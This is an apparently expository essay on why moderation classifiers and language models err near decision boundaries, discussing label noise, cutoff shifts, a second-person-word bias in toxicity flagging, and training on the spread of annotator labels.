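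Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts and codebooks is a source of disagreement for both people and models. The influence of noisy human judgment is hard to rule out entirely, since language models learn what "emotive" means from text written by people who use the word in different ways. But cleaning the labels for a particular norm would not fix a blurred concept that a model acquired from general text.

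### Why errors would gather near the boundary anyway

A classifier that is nearly right makes its errors near the boundary even if every training label is correct. The learner that saw 1,000 correctly labelled posts under the half-advertising rule misplaced the cutoff by about 0.001, so all of its mistakes lay within that distance of the true cutoff.

Noise in the test labels also makes errors appear to cluster near the boundary. Even a perfect classifier disagrees with single raters mostly on posts near the cutoff, so if those disagreements were plotted against severity, they would cluster there even though the classifier had made no errors. To count the model's own errors, researchers need test labels more reliable than a single rater's.

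People and models may also disagree about the same text because it leaves out the deciding fact. This may have happened with the Reddit comments that moderators disagreed about.

Researchers often use circular reasoning to decide which cases are near the boundary. *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (Vembu and Zilles, 2016) takes strong disagreement among annotators to mean that an example lies near the boundary, and uses the amount of disagreement to measure the example's difficulty. That may be a sensible way to choose training examples. But if "near the boundary" means "raters disagree", the claim that labels are noisiest there is true by definition, so no data could contradict it. The split between clear and ambiguous texts in the study by Nakamura and colleagues has the same limitation.

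A fair test needs a measure of distance from the boundary that doesn't come from the labels. For a threshold rule, this is easy to get by comparing a post's number of links with the limit. For "spammy", researchers could ask one group of people which of two posts is spammier, build a scale from their answers, and have a different group decide which posts break the policy. They could then see whether the second group disagrees most in the middle of the scale, or whether it also disagrees about posts the first group ranked as extreme.

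### Cleaning only the borderline labels

To isolate the effect of noisy labels, researchers could train the same model three times on the same posts. The first version would use the original labels. For the second, a panel would carefully discuss and correct the labels on borderline posts only. For the third, the panel would instead correct the labels on an equal number of clear posts. The researchers would test all three versions on new posts whose verdicts a panel had settled. If noisy borderline labels cause borderline errors, only the second version should do much better than the first on borderline posts.

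Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, ran an experiment that comes close, although they removed the difficult training cases instead of correcting them. Twenty annotators judged whether words in ten texts were semantically new or related to an earlier word. A word counted as easy if at most two annotators, or at least seventeen, saw a relation, and as hard if the split was closer but at least 60% still agreed. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on different parts of the data and tested it on words it had not seen, averaging the results over 25 random divisions.

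| Training data | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy words only | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard words | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard words only | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Removing the hard words from training raised accuracy on easy words by 1.7 percentage points, which is hard case bias in real data. But accuracy on the hard words fell by about one point, so the gap between easy and hard words widened from 11 points to nearly 14. In this experiment, noisy training labels made easy cases slightly harder but cannot account for the gap.

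The bottom row suggests a better explanation, which is that the two features used contain little information about the words that divide people. Both are automatic estimates of how closely a word is related to earlier ones. The classifier trained only on hard words labeled every word "new" in 24 of the 25 runs, so its scores are close to those from always answering "new". On hard words, the other two classifiers score only two or three points higher than that.

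A hard case can mislead a classifier even when it is labelled correctly. In one example, a text mentioned an observation deck. The feature based on dictionary definitions linked "deck" to the earlier word "buy", because "deck" can mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. Most annotators correctly saw no relation. After training on cases like this, the classifier relied less on the dictionary feature and missed easy relations that only that feature could detect, such as the one between "stall" and "market". Its recall on easy related words fell from 53% to 42%. A feature that distinguished the senses of "deck" might have prevented this, but better labels would not have.

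Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also found hard words both close to the classifier's boundary and far from it, another reason not to treat disagreement as a measure of distance.

The experiment doesn't settle the question for moderation. Removing a case discards its content along with its label, so correcting the labels might have helped where removing the cases didn't. The test labels for hard words were majority votes, and another twenty annotators could well have reversed a vote of twelve to eight. The experiment also used a linear classifier with two features, whereas a modern language model has far more evidence available and can memorise individual mistakes in its training data.

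### Errors that noisy labels do not explain

Random noise in the raters' perception produces mistakes in both directions, while a model whose cutoff differs from the raters' makes mistakes in only one. If a forum's raters flag posts above a severity of 5 and a model flags those above 4, the model wrongly flags every post in between and gets the rest right. These errors lie next to the boundary, but noise doesn't cause them, and raising the model's cutoff to 5 would remove them.

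Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found what looks like such a shift in a study of 1.25 million comments on news articles. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its crowd raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments qualified. Given the same question and definitions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a 5% sample. If severity followed a bell curve, the crowd's cutoff would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average comment and Haiku's about 0.8.

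But the shift explains only part of the discrepancy. A model that ranked comments as the crowd does but used a lower cutoff would flag nearly everything the crowd calls toxic. On the 5% sample, Haiku flagged only 65% of those comments, and 19% of the comments the crowd considered non-toxic. Some of the discrepancy must come from the crowd's mistakes, since most comments had only four raters. Yue and Vance traced much of the rest to the word "you".

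Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person word as toxic and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post". Replacing "you" with "they" in clearly non-toxic comments deep in a discussion lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%.

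These errors also occur in cases that aren't borderline. Among comments that no rater had called toxic or marked as insulting, Haiku flagged 8% of those without a second-person word and 43% of those with four or more. It seems unlikely that the raters missed hostility because they saw each comment on its own. When other raters saw the comment that each reply was answering, they called 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% when raters saw the replies alone.

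Correcting the cutoff reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Yue and Vance also had Haiku and Sonnet rate comments from 0 to 100 and counted only the highest-rated ones as toxic, so that each model flagged as many comments as the crowd did. They held five open models to the crowd's rate too. Even then, all seven models were more likely to flag a non-toxic comment if it contained at least four second-person words than if it contained none, by a factor of between 3.3 and 5.1.

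A bias like this can reverse a conclusion about a whole forum, because replies deep in a discussion address someone more often than opening comments do. With each level of reply, the share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points in the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's first set of verdicts. High overall agreement does not rule this out. Yue and Vance prove that a model could flag as many comments as the crowd, agree with it at a kappa of 0.9, and still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

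Developers can also introduce errors by asking raters the wrong question. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) asked some participants only whether an item had certain factual features. Others read a rule against those features and decided whether the same items broke it. Participants reported the features more often than they found violations, even though the rule forbade anything with those features, so converting the factual answers into verdicts would overcount violations. Models trained on the factual labels produced harsher judgments than models trained on verdicts.

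Suppose a forum bans "aggressive sales language" and pays raters to mark every post that contains any. They mark 200 posts. If the forum had asked them which posts break the rule, they might have named only 150, because they would have excused a joke or a single excited sentence. A model trained on the marks will wrongly flag the other 50, even if every mark is accurate and the forum collects many more. The risk is greatest when someone turns a vague standard into a list of checkable features, because the features may be easy to label and still not match what people would condemn.

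The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect on errors. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 language models what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb about social and moral conduct. The models chose from five options, and the researchers measured how many steps each answer was from the most common human one. Llama 3.1 8B was off by about 0.8 steps with a bare list of options and about 2.5 when the prompt also described each option, while GPT-3.5 Turbo became more accurate with the descriptions. The human answers were the same throughout, so noise in them can't explain why the errors changed. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

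### Training on the spread of labels

Instead of cleaning borderline labels, developers can keep the disagreement and train on it. If three of five raters call a post spammy, the developers score the model's stated probability q with the loss

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q is 0.6. The model then learns to estimate the label probability η(x) instead of only which side of one half it falls on.

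*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared the two approaches on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. Training on the spread of labels reduced the calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence differs from its actual accuracy, from 0.070 to 0.019. Accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Drawing one person's label at random for each photograph in each training round worked equally well, because it gives the same loss on average. Shuffling the sets of labels among the photographs reduced accuracy to 12%, so the benefit depends on matching each photograph with people's disagreement about that photograph.

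The same reasoning should hold for a vague standard, although sorting photographs isn't applying a norm. A forum could use a well-calibrated model to decide clear posts automatically and send those with a probability near one half to a moderator. The forum shouldn't expect many more correct verdicts on borderline posts, because the label probability crosses one half at the same severity whether the model learns the spread of labels or the majority label.
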